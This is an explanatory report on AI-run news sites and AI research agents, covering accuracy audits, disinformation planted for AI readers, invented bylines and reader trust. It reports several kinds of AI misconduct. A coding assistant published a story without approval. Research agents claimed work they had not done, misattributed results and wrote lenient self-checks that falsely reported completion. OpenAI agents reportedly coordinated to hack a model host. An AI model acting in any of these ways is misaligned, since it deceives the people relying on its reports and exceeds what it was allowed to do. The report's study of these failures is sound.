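RuntimeWire became widely known in August 2026, when it beat the technology magazine Wired by more than three hours to a story about a conference none of its staff attended. At the conference, OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,200 of its AI agents had begun communicating with one another to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Merket saw an OpenAI executive's post about the session, found a transcript of the livestream and fed it to his system, which compared it with official materials and earlier records of the incident. The first version went online about six minutes later.

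Merket himself decided that the disclosure was news and that the evidence was strong enough, so a human did sign off on this story, though hurriedly. He told Wired that he was "moving really fast" because he knew reporters in the audience were after the same scoop (quoted in Roush, 2026, *When an AI news site breaks a story*). Competition puts the same pressure on every newsroom, but an editor who can have a finished draft in minutes has less time to doubt the story.

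Routine stories are the ones published without a person reading them first. The site had published nearly 2,000 articles since May when Forward Future described it. The figure of six in ten covers only a recent month, but if it held for the whole period, agents released about 800 stories on their own. Merket says he works 14 to 16 hours a day, and the system costs roughly $100 a day to run. If a story is wrong or unfair, he said, "it is my problem to fix." He told Kahn that his responsibility begins before an article exists, when he sets the standards and decides what the system may publish automatically.

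Merket's byline is less informative about who did the work. One RuntimeWire investigation found traces of an unannounced meeting recorder in Anthropic's desktop software. The site published digital fingerprints of the files, which let others who check the evidence confirm that they have the same version. It labelled the article as Merket's original reporting but did not disclose whether he searched the files himself or sent agents to do it.

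### A wrong day in Croatia

Moj Kraj covers more than 124 localities and produces roughly 100 drafts a day. Only 20 to 30 of them score high enough to be published, and the score includes neutrality. The value of rejecting so many drafts depends on what the score measures, because a neutral story can still have the facts wrong.

In November 2026 the site published an obituary of a film educator that gave the wrong day for his death. The software found support for Friday but missed a source that gave Saturday, according to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), an article by an AI journalist working under human review. Jauk corrected the obituary after the Croatian Film Association contacted him.

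The mistake shows a weakness in a common method of automated checking, which looks for a source that supports each sentence. The sentence about Friday had one. A better check would also look for sources that contradict the sentence. The *Editorial Standards* of Carrier Atlas, a trade site that publishes some of its stories automatically, require an article to acknowledge when sources disagree about a date or a figure, and not simply pick one. That rule would have helped Moj Kraj only if the software had detected the second source.

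The same standards forbid naming source publications in the text, on the grounds that the article is itself the reporting. This leaves readers with less information for checking a figure they doubt. Tucson Daily Brief, by contrast, links its roundup items to their sources.

### What counts as routine in Tucson

De Leon, a senior reporter at Consumer Reports, runs Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time and gives some types of story more attention than others. For a council meeting, his software transcribes the audio and drafts a report, which he checks against the transcript and edits. The transcription can mangle Spanish-language names, which is a serious fault in Tucson. He says these drafts are about 90% ready for publication. The site labels each item to show how he made it. The label on one council report lists the model that drafted it and the person who edited it, and a list of food permits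 is marked as made without a model.

The morning roundup can include sensitive stories, even though it condenses news that other organisations have already reported. The roundup for 4 December, *Mayes says her office will help write a bill* (De Leon, 2026), has items on road works and a new bike lane, but also repeats a television station's report of hazing allegations against a named university fraternity. The item is carefully worded, using "allegedly", and links to the station. Redazione Zero might well have excluded the story, and Carrier Atlas would have held it for a person to review, because its rules bar automatic publication of criminal allegations or claims of wrongdoing by a named person. An operator who wants to protect people from false accusations has to sort stories by their content rather than by the section they appear in.

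De Leon's most serious failure came when a coding assistant that was never supposed to publish anything by itself put a feature about proposed school closures online without his specific approval. The feature included a school that the district had already taken off the list. Parents there could have spent an evening worrying about a closure that was no longer planned. De Leon withdrew the story. A replacement went up at the same address with no note about the earlier version, so returning readers would not have learned that the first one was wrong. He now requires explicit approval before the assistant changes anything readers can see.

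At The Raytrace, his site about video games, De Leon also experimented with letting software decide whether to ask a company for comment. Two requests about the same story went to a game company's merchandise help desk, and a third concerned a story he had already dropped. He added checks for a press address and for an earlier unanswered request, and an email now stays in drafts if the model cannot decide. A misdirected email is a small embarrassment in a story about a video game, but if the story accuses someone, it could run without a reply because that person never received the question.

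### Newspapers for rent

A larger operator could put one editor in charge of far more stories than De Leon handles. Daily News, the network of AI-written local papers, works as a franchise. Editors pay the company at least $299 a month and, once subscriptions have covered that fee, give it half of any further revenue. Only some applicants have worked in journalism. Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney, runs the papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. He told Columbia Journalism Review that he spends four to six hours a day working with the AI agents, an average of two hours or less per city.

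The company lets editors make as many or as few decisions as they like, so even an edition with a human editor may contain stories that nobody has read. The notice on the 11 fully automated papers does not cover these editions. *AI 'newsroom' coming to your town in Colorado?* (Hutchins, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Paul Allen, expects to cover thousands of communities within months, and that the company has been approaching people in Colorado. Some of the places it wants to cover, such as Aurora and Ouray, already have a local newspaper.

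### Correspondents who do not exist

The operators described so far put their own names on their projects. Others have published under the names of invented people, which hides the lack of human review and makes it harder to find anyone to complain to.

At the Italian site We-News, AI agents did everything except add the photographs, according to Zazoom Social News' *Il caso del giornale senza giornalisti dietro c'è solo un'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a short summary of a July report by the news site Fanpage. The next day, *Sito di informazione tutto fatto dall'IA, partono le segnalazioni* (Rossi, 2026) reported a complaint to Agcom, Italy's communications regulator, about a news site made entirely by AI, apparently We-News. *Anche a Ferrara la giornalista virtuale che firma le notizie* (2026), from the local outlet Estense.com, says FNSI, the national journalists' union, made a complaint,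 and describes a portal whose correspondent for the province of Ferrara, Martina Fogli, was invented by AI.

A complaint does not establish that anyone broke the law, and a story under an invented name can still be true. But a local correspondent's byline suggests that the writer lives in the area, can go to the scene and knows whom to ask. Readers who believe that may trust the story more than they would the same words from a program that reads press releases. Redazione Zero also publishes without human review, but it does so openly, so its readers can decide how much that matters.

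Invented bylines predate AI agents. News Machines lists Sports Illustrated among the earlier cases of fake AI-generated authors. In 2023 Futurism found that the magazine's website had credited product reviews to people who did not exist, with machine-made portraits. The publisher said that an outside company had supplied the articles and assured it that humans wrote them under pen names. Outsiders had little way to check this. A false byline conceals that the named writer doesn't exist, and it also leaves readers unable to tell whether a person or a machine made a mistake.

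### Four corrections, out of how many errors?

None of these outlets has published an independent audit of its accuracy, and Abu-Fadel points out that Kahn's article doesn't provide one. Most of the evidence comes from the founders, who have been fairly candid about particular failures, but their accounts don't show how common failures are. De Leon estimates that his drafts are 90% ready, but that isn't an accuracy rate. It could mean that one draft in ten needs serious work, or that nearly every draft needs a little.

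Redazione Zero's four corrections are no easier to interpret, because an outlet can keep its count low by ignoring complaints as well as by making few errors. The American newspapers in Maier's survey corrected less than 2% of their flawed stories. At that rate, four corrections would imply more than 200 flawed stories, but if Redazione Zero corrected every mistake, there would be only four. The site promises to answer complaints within 48 hours, so it may correct reported errors far more often than those newspapers did, but the promise doesn't cover errors that nobody reports.

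AI-native newsrooms may also hear about fewer of their errors than ordinary newspapers. When a reporter interviews five people for a story, those five can spot mistakes in it, even if most would never report one. A system that assembles stories from documents and other outlets' coverage may interview nobody. Moj Kraj learned about the wrong date because a film association knew the man and got in touch. If a story about a sewer contract gets a figure wrong, there may be no reader who knows the right one.

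## How accurate is machine-written news, and do readers trust it?

Without audits of the AI-native outlets, the best outside evidence comes from studies of a related product, the chatbots that people ask about the news. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part.

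### Five ways to get an answer wrong

In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions, all of which audiences had really asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT was then running the model GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, on five criteria:

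- Accuracy: whether the facts are right and the quotations match their source.
- Sourcing: whether the cited source supports the claim.
- Opinion and fact: whether a reader can tell one from the other.
- Editorialisation: whether the answer adds a judgement that the cited source does not contain.
- Context: whether a non-expert gets a complete picture that does not mislead.

They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The products differed mostly in sourcing, where Gemini had significant problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

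Quotations were a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that included a quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, and the rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity reworded a union leader's quotation and apparently invented two others.

Many other errors were outdated facts. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, weeks after his death, although Copilot's answer included the date he died. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

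The 45% is not directly comparable with the 48% of American newspaper stories in which Maier's sources found an error, because the two studies counted different things. The EBU and BBC also did not grade human-written answers alongside the machine's. Borderline grades warrant some caution because the graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, and the EBU and BBC used the report to ask regulators to act.

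The models have also been replaced several times since the study, and they were already improving. In the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU and BBC do not appear to have repeated the study in 2026, so it is now a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often current models make them.

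### An answer is not an article

A chatbot has to find its own sources within seconds, guided only by the user's wording, while an automated council report starts from a transcript the operator has already chosen. That removes many sourcing problems, since a system with one transcript is very unlikely to cite the wrong broadcaster. An operator can also pay for a stronger model than the free ones in the study and have other agents check the draft.

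But some of the chatbots' mistakes could also appear in a machine-written article. When a Lithuanian broadcaster asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page that Gemini cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Gemini had found the right document but misread it, and a model writing an article from a council transcript can make the same kind of mistake.

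Articles also contain more claims than short answers do. Suppose a story makes 25 factual claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. About 22% of such stories would contain at least one error. Each claim would need about a 99.8% chance of being right for 95% of stories to have no errors.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis compared claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, with the pages the summaries cite, which is closer to the measurement a newsroom needs. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the researchers found no support in the cited pages for about one claim in nine. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. An unsupported claim may be true, but an editor could not confirm it from the sources given. A newsroom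 would want separate figures for claims that contradict the cited source, which are wrong, and claims that go beyond it, which need more research.

### Guessing

Documents often leave out something a story needs, such as a councillor's first name or the cost of a project. A model can leave a gap, look the fact up or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with *AA-Omniscience*, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong instead of admitting that it does not know, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

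Even the best models have many occasions to guess. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from around September 2026, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered only 67% of the questions correctly at maximum effort.

A model's hallucination rate is the share of questions it answers wrongly out of those it fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its statements are false. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, answered half of the other 30 wrongly and declined the rest, it would give 15 false answers. A second model that answered only 40 correctly but had a hallucination rate of 10% would give six. The second might be the safer choice for a site that publishes without review, even though its stories would have more gaps.

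A low rate doesn't make a model fit to write news either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In the same ranking, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

AI news agents can usually search for a missing fact, so they have less need to guess than a model working from memory. The risk of guessing is greatest for facts that are not online, which are common in local news.

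### Planting a false story

Someone who wants to get a lie into an AI-written newspaper can publish it where the newspaper's agents will look, without having to break into its software. Pro-Kremlin networks already produce large numbers of articles and use generative AI to write more.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate varied widely by chatbot. The Decoder gives the 2025 rates as 10% for Claude and about 17% for Gemini, while Perplexity repeated almost half the claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% in January 2026 for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude,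 Gemini and Grok.

The increase in false answers between 2024 and 2025 came as chatbots stopped declining questions. The share they declined fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures that the EBU and BBC cite. If chatbots rejected the false claim whenever they answered without repeating it, the share of correct answers rose from 51% to 65% while the share of false ones nearly doubled. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both the benefit and the harm to companies giving chatbots access to the web and making them decline fewer questions. An AI newsroom doesn't have customers waiting for an answer, as a chatbot company does, so it can choose the older behaviour and not run a story it cannot confirm.

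Each of NewsGuard's 2026 audits covers only ten false claims, so one unusually persuasive lie can shift the result. NPR and NewsGuard ran a somewhat larger test in mid-July 2026, with 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since the previous December. For each narrative, they wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

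Six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google disputed the method, arguing that the questions were rare and that many of the failed responses still gave useful context.

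Even the good result is less reassuring for a newsroom. NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 narratives, and most were weeks or months old, so the chatbots could often find an existing debunking. A newsroom's agents may encounter a lie on its first day, before anyone has debunked it. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those conditions are usual in the first hours of a story and almost permanent in a town without a newspaper.

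Some planted stories also use a real outlet's name. A pro-Russian network circulated a video, made to look like a report from the French magazine Le Point, claiming that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to Le Point and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. A checking agent could have caught this by looking for the report on the magazine's own site. It could also trace a claim back to its independent sources, so that fifty sites that copied one video would count as one source.

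### What accuracy depends on

Different kinds of news depend on different evidence, so a system that is reliable for one may be poor at another.

| Kind of news | Evidence | What a check against the source can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data, such as company earnings | A feed with labelled fields | Wrong figures and names | Faults in the feed, or a share split |
| Public documents, such as council records | Recordings, transcripts, minutes | Invented votes and altered quotations | Transcription errors, and anything officials kept off the record |
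| Rewritten reports | Other outlets and press releases | Distortions of the original | A false or planted original |
| Breaking events | Early accounts that keep changing | Claims that no account contains | Accounts that were mistaken or are now out of date |
| Original reporting | Witnesses and confidential sources | Misquotations, if there is a recording | Lies, faulty memories and questions nobody asked |

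Checking a story against its source can reveal a mismatch between the two, but not an error in the source itself. One Copilot answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006. A check that looked only for a supporting passage would have approved the claim, while one that also compared the article's date with the claim's tense would have stopped it. Operators can therefore catch some of these errors by adding such rules, but no comparable rule exists for when a company lies in a press release about something only it knows.

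The graders' results roughly fit this ordering. Fast-moving stories and tangled timelines caused the most trouble, and settled facts caused the least. The study did not test original reporting, because its chatbots could only use material that was already published.

An AI agent can email a witness or perhaps phone one, and a recording would let other software check the quotations. Deciding whether to believe the witness is harder. A reporter checking an account of a car crash might visit the street, notice that the witness could not have seen the crash from there, and ask the shopkeeper opposite. Confidential sources also have to believe that nobody will expose them. If an outlet sends the conversation to an outside company's model, the source has to trust that company's security as well as trusting the reporter to keep quiet. Publishing the evidence might identify the source, so readers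 have to rely on the outlet's judgement.

### True sentences, misleading stories

A story can pass every factual check and still mislead. Suppose 12 residents speak at a council meeting about closing a library, and 11 oppose it. An AI system quotes one opponent and one supporter under a headline about divided residents. Each sentence matches the transcript, but readers wrongly conclude that the speakers were evenly split.

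The order of the facts can also mislead. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked Copilot whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it mentioned his resignation as an adviser to Trump in a way that implied the salute had caused it. The EBU and BBC's context grades capture some of these faults, but graders can reasonably disagree about how much background a reader needs in a way they shouldn't about a fact such as the date of a resignation.

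A small error can be unfair to a named person or organisation. In a BBC evaluation, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after the courts cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the police had begun the new investigation while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's evaluator called the error materially unfair to the police. Comparing dates with the source would have caught this error, but it would not reveal that a story accusing someone of misconduct had left out their denial, or that nobody had asked for their response.

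Chatbot studies cannot measure how well AI chooses stories, because researchers choose the questions. A newsroom's AI agents choose their own subjects, but only from what they can read. Software that works from transcripts and press releases will tend to cover councils that publish recordings and companies with press offices. It is likely to miss a landlord who quietly stops repairing flats, because no transcript or press release records it. Accuracy scores don't include these omissions, because auditors check only published stories.

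### Slant

Owners have always been able to influence their newspapers, but they usually needed the cooperation of editors and reporters, who could object, resign or tell a rival paper. The operator of an automated outlet can influence every later story by adding one line to its instructions, such as a rule to avoid stories about a certain advertiser, and no employee has to agree. Publishing the instructions helps only if outsiders can confirm that the published version is the one the system uses.

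Slant can also come from the company that made the model. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects, even when the user had not mentioned him. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions. The behavior was discovered because users could see the searches, but the same preference, if learned in training, might leave no visible sign.

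Sometimes neither the operator nor the model's maker intends the slant. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in both Chinese and English. The answers in Chinese were more favourable, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They attribute this to state control of the press, which shapes the text available in a language. If so, a newsroom could pick up a government's point of view just by using a model in that country's language.

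An operator can test for some of this by changing the names in a document. It could give the system a lawsuit against the company that made its model, then the same lawsuit with a competitor as the defendant, and compare the headlines, the space given to each side and the decision to publish. One pair proves little because a model's output varies from run to run, but a consistent difference across several hundred pairs would be hard to explain without bias. Redazione Zero, whose agents use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, has good reason to run this test on its coverage of those two companies.

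### What readers say

Most people say they do not want AI to write their news. For *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries between 14 August and 28 September. On average, 67% were comfortable with news made by humans and 12% with news made entirely by AI. The share comfortable with fully AI-made news was no higher than in the 2025 survey, although weekly use of AI tools rose from 34% to 51% in the six countries in both surveys.

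Having a person check the machine does little to make readers more comfortable with AI-made news. Comfort rose only to 19% with some human oversight, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. In American figures that Simon gives in *Should journalists use AI for writing?*, 25% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 43% with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI. Readers appear to care more about who does the work than about whether somebody approves it. An outlet that hired editors to approve machine-written stories might therefore reduce its errors without persuading many doubters.

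These responses concern news production in the abstract, and people behave differently when AI is convenient. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) found that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted its answers. The two findings mostly describe different people. Only about 9% of respondents in the six long-running countries used AI for news, so roughly one person in 15 both used it and trusted it. People who distrust chatbots presumably do not ask them for news.

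Even among users, only 21% said they used AI because its information was more reliable than other sources, compared with 64% who chose speed and ease. Few users check the answers they get. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

Reeves (2026) argues in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* that an AI answer gets its credibility from the publishers it names. If so, sourcing errors are more harmful than they look, because readers who never open the link will trust a false claim attributed to the BBC as if the BBC had made it. Errors can also reduce trust in the publisher. In separate BBC research from 2025, 42% of British adults said that errors in an AI summary would make them trust the original news source less.

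That research also found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, while journalists that same year found significant accuracy problems in one in five chatbot answers.

### What a label does

In a 2023 survey of 1,483 people by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, cited in CJR's *Can AI Tools Meet Journalistic Standards?*, more than 80% thought news organisations should tell their audience when AI has been involved. But Toff and Simon's paper *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* describes an experiment in which disclosure reduced trust. They showed Americans news articles that AI had generated, with or without a label saying so. People trusted the labelled articles less, even though they did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. The drop in trust was concentrated among people who trusted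 the news more to begin with.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less willing to share it. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written it, so the label does not help readers tell true headlines from false ones. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

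Both experiments used single articles or headlines, whereas an outlet's regular readers may learn from experience that its labelled stories are accurate. Until they do, operators who disclose their use of AI face the penalty. An outlet that invents a local correspondent avoids it until the deception is discovered.

Altay and Gilardi traced the label's effect to readers' assumption that AI had written the headline entirely, with no human supervision. A publisher that also labels stories an editor has checked thoroughly would therefore do better with a more specific label. Toff and Simon found that most of the loss of trust disappeared when an article listed the sources the AI had used, which even outlets without editors can do.

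## How reliable are papers written by AI research agents?

Readers can sometimes check a news story about a council meeting against the recording. A scientific paper is harder to check because most readers never open the code and output files behind it. Studies of machine-written papers have therefore measured both how well a manuscript does with reviewers and whether it accurately describes the work.

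### From an idea to a manuscript

The AI Scientist, the system whose makers submitted three papers to a workshop and withdrew the successful one, works in four phases. Given an area of machine learning, it builds a collection of research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan. It searches a database of published papers and discards ideas too close to existing work.

The system then runs experiments. The version that produced the workshop papers writes its own starting code and explores a branching tree of variants. It gets a basic implementation working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. The best-performing variant from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

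The system takes notes after every experiment, and in the third phase it uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section. It searches for references in 20 rounds and writes a justification for each one it adds. Finally, an automated reviewer combines five machine-written reviews into a decision to accept or reject.

Yamada and colleagues tested this reviewer on human-written papers from 2025 and found that it matched a conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers match one another's. But it would have accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected, whereas human reviewers in an earlier experiment made that mistake 17% of the time.

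### Three papers at a workshop

Human reviewers gave one of the three submissions scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33. This put it in the top 45% of the 43 papers they reviewed, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a main conference, usually with lower standards. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, ICLR 2025. It also focused on disappointing results, so a paper reporting that an idea had not worked was a good fit. The team's own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

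The team had picked these three papers from a larger number, checking that each fitted the workshop's theme, that its code ran and implemented the idea, and that its formatting was correct. One success out of three therefore doesn't mean that a third of the system's output would pass. The team planned to withdraw all three papers to avoid setting a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on rules for disclosing and evaluating it.

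The experiment used models available by early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current systems can do. But it shows that a machine-written paper could satisfy reviewers at this level well before the more capable models of 2026 were released.

### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference with AI systems as both main authors and reviewers. Its organisers received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete, according to their paper *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed every complete paper. Human experts then read the 79 with the best scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

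Human co-authors had to estimate how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the manuscript. They estimated that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23% of the complete submissions, but in only 15% of the accepted papers. This implies that about one in eight of the almost fully automated papers was accepted, compared with about one in five of the others. The authors most often used OpenAI's GPT models, which contributed to 62.5% of the accepted papers.

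The organisers' software searched the web for every reference. It found nothing suspicious in 111 papers (about 44%) and flagged at least one possible fabrication in each of the others. Some flags were probably false alarms, so the share of papers with invented references was probably below 56%, but it was still far higher than the roughly 1% that GPTZero confirmed at NeurIPS the same year.

The AI reviewers caught some real problems, such as a paper whose abstract and main text named different genes as the best predictor of a disease's course. But they were sometimes far too generous. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that some of its experiments were unfinished or that it showed only the favourable ones, and couldn't tell which from the manuscript.

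### Comparing the paper with the work

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the work behind AI-written manuscripts as well as the manuscripts themselves. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each study, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, a description of the new direction, and every condition the result had to meet. The agent had to submit a paper, its code and its experiment logs.

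The agents could search the internet and work without a time limit, and on six of the problems they had a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. If an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times so that it could review and improve its work.

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. An AI judge compared each paper with its code and logs. Only 21 papers passed the integrity check, which required that a paper's claims match the record and that the agent had not cheated. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had no passes. None of the 135 papers met the scientists' conditions for a successful study.

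The integrity check applied about 18 criteria to each paper, and a paper that failed any of them failed the check. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the criteria overall, but only 73% of its papers met all of them. When Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the criteria, 87% of Astra's papers passed, as did 60% each of GPT-5.6 Sol's and Opus 5.5's. The other six agents still had no passing papers, so the strictness of the check does not explain their results.

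Lee and colleagues did not run the same check on human papers, and some would surely fail it, judging by the mistakes in the re-examined psychology articles. The best-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, was also the judge, so it graded its own papers as well as the others. A second AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30, but it also rated the two OpenAI models' papers the cleanest.

The most common fault, in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and the code. In 85 papers the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not done. For example, one agent reported training a model for 400 passes through the data when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions after running nine.

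Claude Fable 5 made an error that its own check failed to catch. It planned four groups of experiments at each of two settings, but the program it wrote to launch them left out all four groups at one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, but based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported that all 41 experiments were complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checking of this general kind in 58 of them.

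### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the unsupported numbers in the papers from Into the Unknown were misattributed rather than made up. They were real numbers that the agent had taken from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

Suppose an agent is testing a new way to forecast a river's level. It runs the method three times with different random starting values and gets average errors of 24, 29 and 31 centimetres, for a mean of 28. The existing method has an error of 27, so the new one is slightly worse. But when the agent writes the paper, it copies the first run's figure into the row for the average and reports an error of 24 centimetres, an 11% improvement.

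Nothing in that paper looks wrong. A suspicious reader who searched the output files for 24 would find it in a sensibly named file, produced by the right method. The reader would have to check which run the number came from to discover that the conclusion should be the opposite. If the agent had invented an error of 19 centimetres, the same search would have found no match.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Forty-five were settings or similar items, not results. Of the 211 results, 158 came from the source the agent claimed, and 53 lacked proper support. Forty-seven of those 53 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and six were not in the files.

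The researchers had deliberately included many numbers that their own software could trace. After they corrected for this, 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Even the missing ones weren't necessarily invented, since an agent might have calculated a figure without saving it, or quoted it from an earlier publication.

In some cases the agent reported the spread of a set of results as their average, or credited its own method with the older method's score. One agent said its approach multiplied the count of a certain quantum operation by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

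A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers. Better tools try to trace each number to the specific result it describes.

In a separate batch of eight papers, none of them from GPT-6 Astra, roughly three in ten reported results lacked proper support after the same correction for sampling. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 60 numbers. Both people who labelled the numbers were on the research team, but they agreed on 45 of the 48 they both examined. The findings also come from a single benchmark, so the balance between misattribution and invention may differ elsewhere.

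Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing papers as "not honest". Alfaqeeh and colleagues consider the typical failure closer to bad record-keeping, and point out that papers almost never failed the criteria designed to catch overt cheating, such as typing results directly into the code. Their explanation fits the numbers better, but it is harder to apply to the 68 papers in which agents claimed to have completed work that they hadn't done. Careless errors can still harm readers who rely on the results as much as deliberate falsehoods do.

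### One model, five systems

The software around a model affects reliability too. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran five research systems on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system wrote 15 papers across five problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers, and the researchers audited all 75.

| System | Reported score held up when rerun | Fabricated references | Method matched the code | Broke the task's rules |
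|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (version 2) | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Meng and colleagues work at Google and built ScientistOne, the system that performed best. They also designed the audit, and they designed ScientistOne to meet the standard behind it, so its lead is much less informative than a win on someone else's test would be. They acknowledge several problems with the comparison. The AI Scientist is designed to train machine-learning models, and they had to rewrite many of its instructions before it produced any valid solutions. They advise readers to ignore its figures for rule-breaking and for matching the code.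 Some of AutoResearchClaw's scores could not be reproduced because helper files were missing when the auditors reran its programs.

The differences in fabricated references are easier to trust, because people checked the flagged entries by hand and the cause is clear. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher let the model write references from memory, and 21% of DeepScientist's and 9% of AI-Researcher's were fabricated. The AI Scientist and ScientistOne took references from scholarly databases and had no fabricated ones. AutoResearchClaw's three fabricated references were all the same entry, which came from a human-compiled list and gave a real paper the wrong title.

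The AI Scientist's unreliable scores seem to be misattributed. When it writes a paper, the model is given results from all four stages of the experiments, and in four of the seven failures it took the score from a different variant of the program than the one it submitted. In one case, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of a variant with one component removed. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but one of the four papers understated its score, which suggests that confusion was at least part of the problem.

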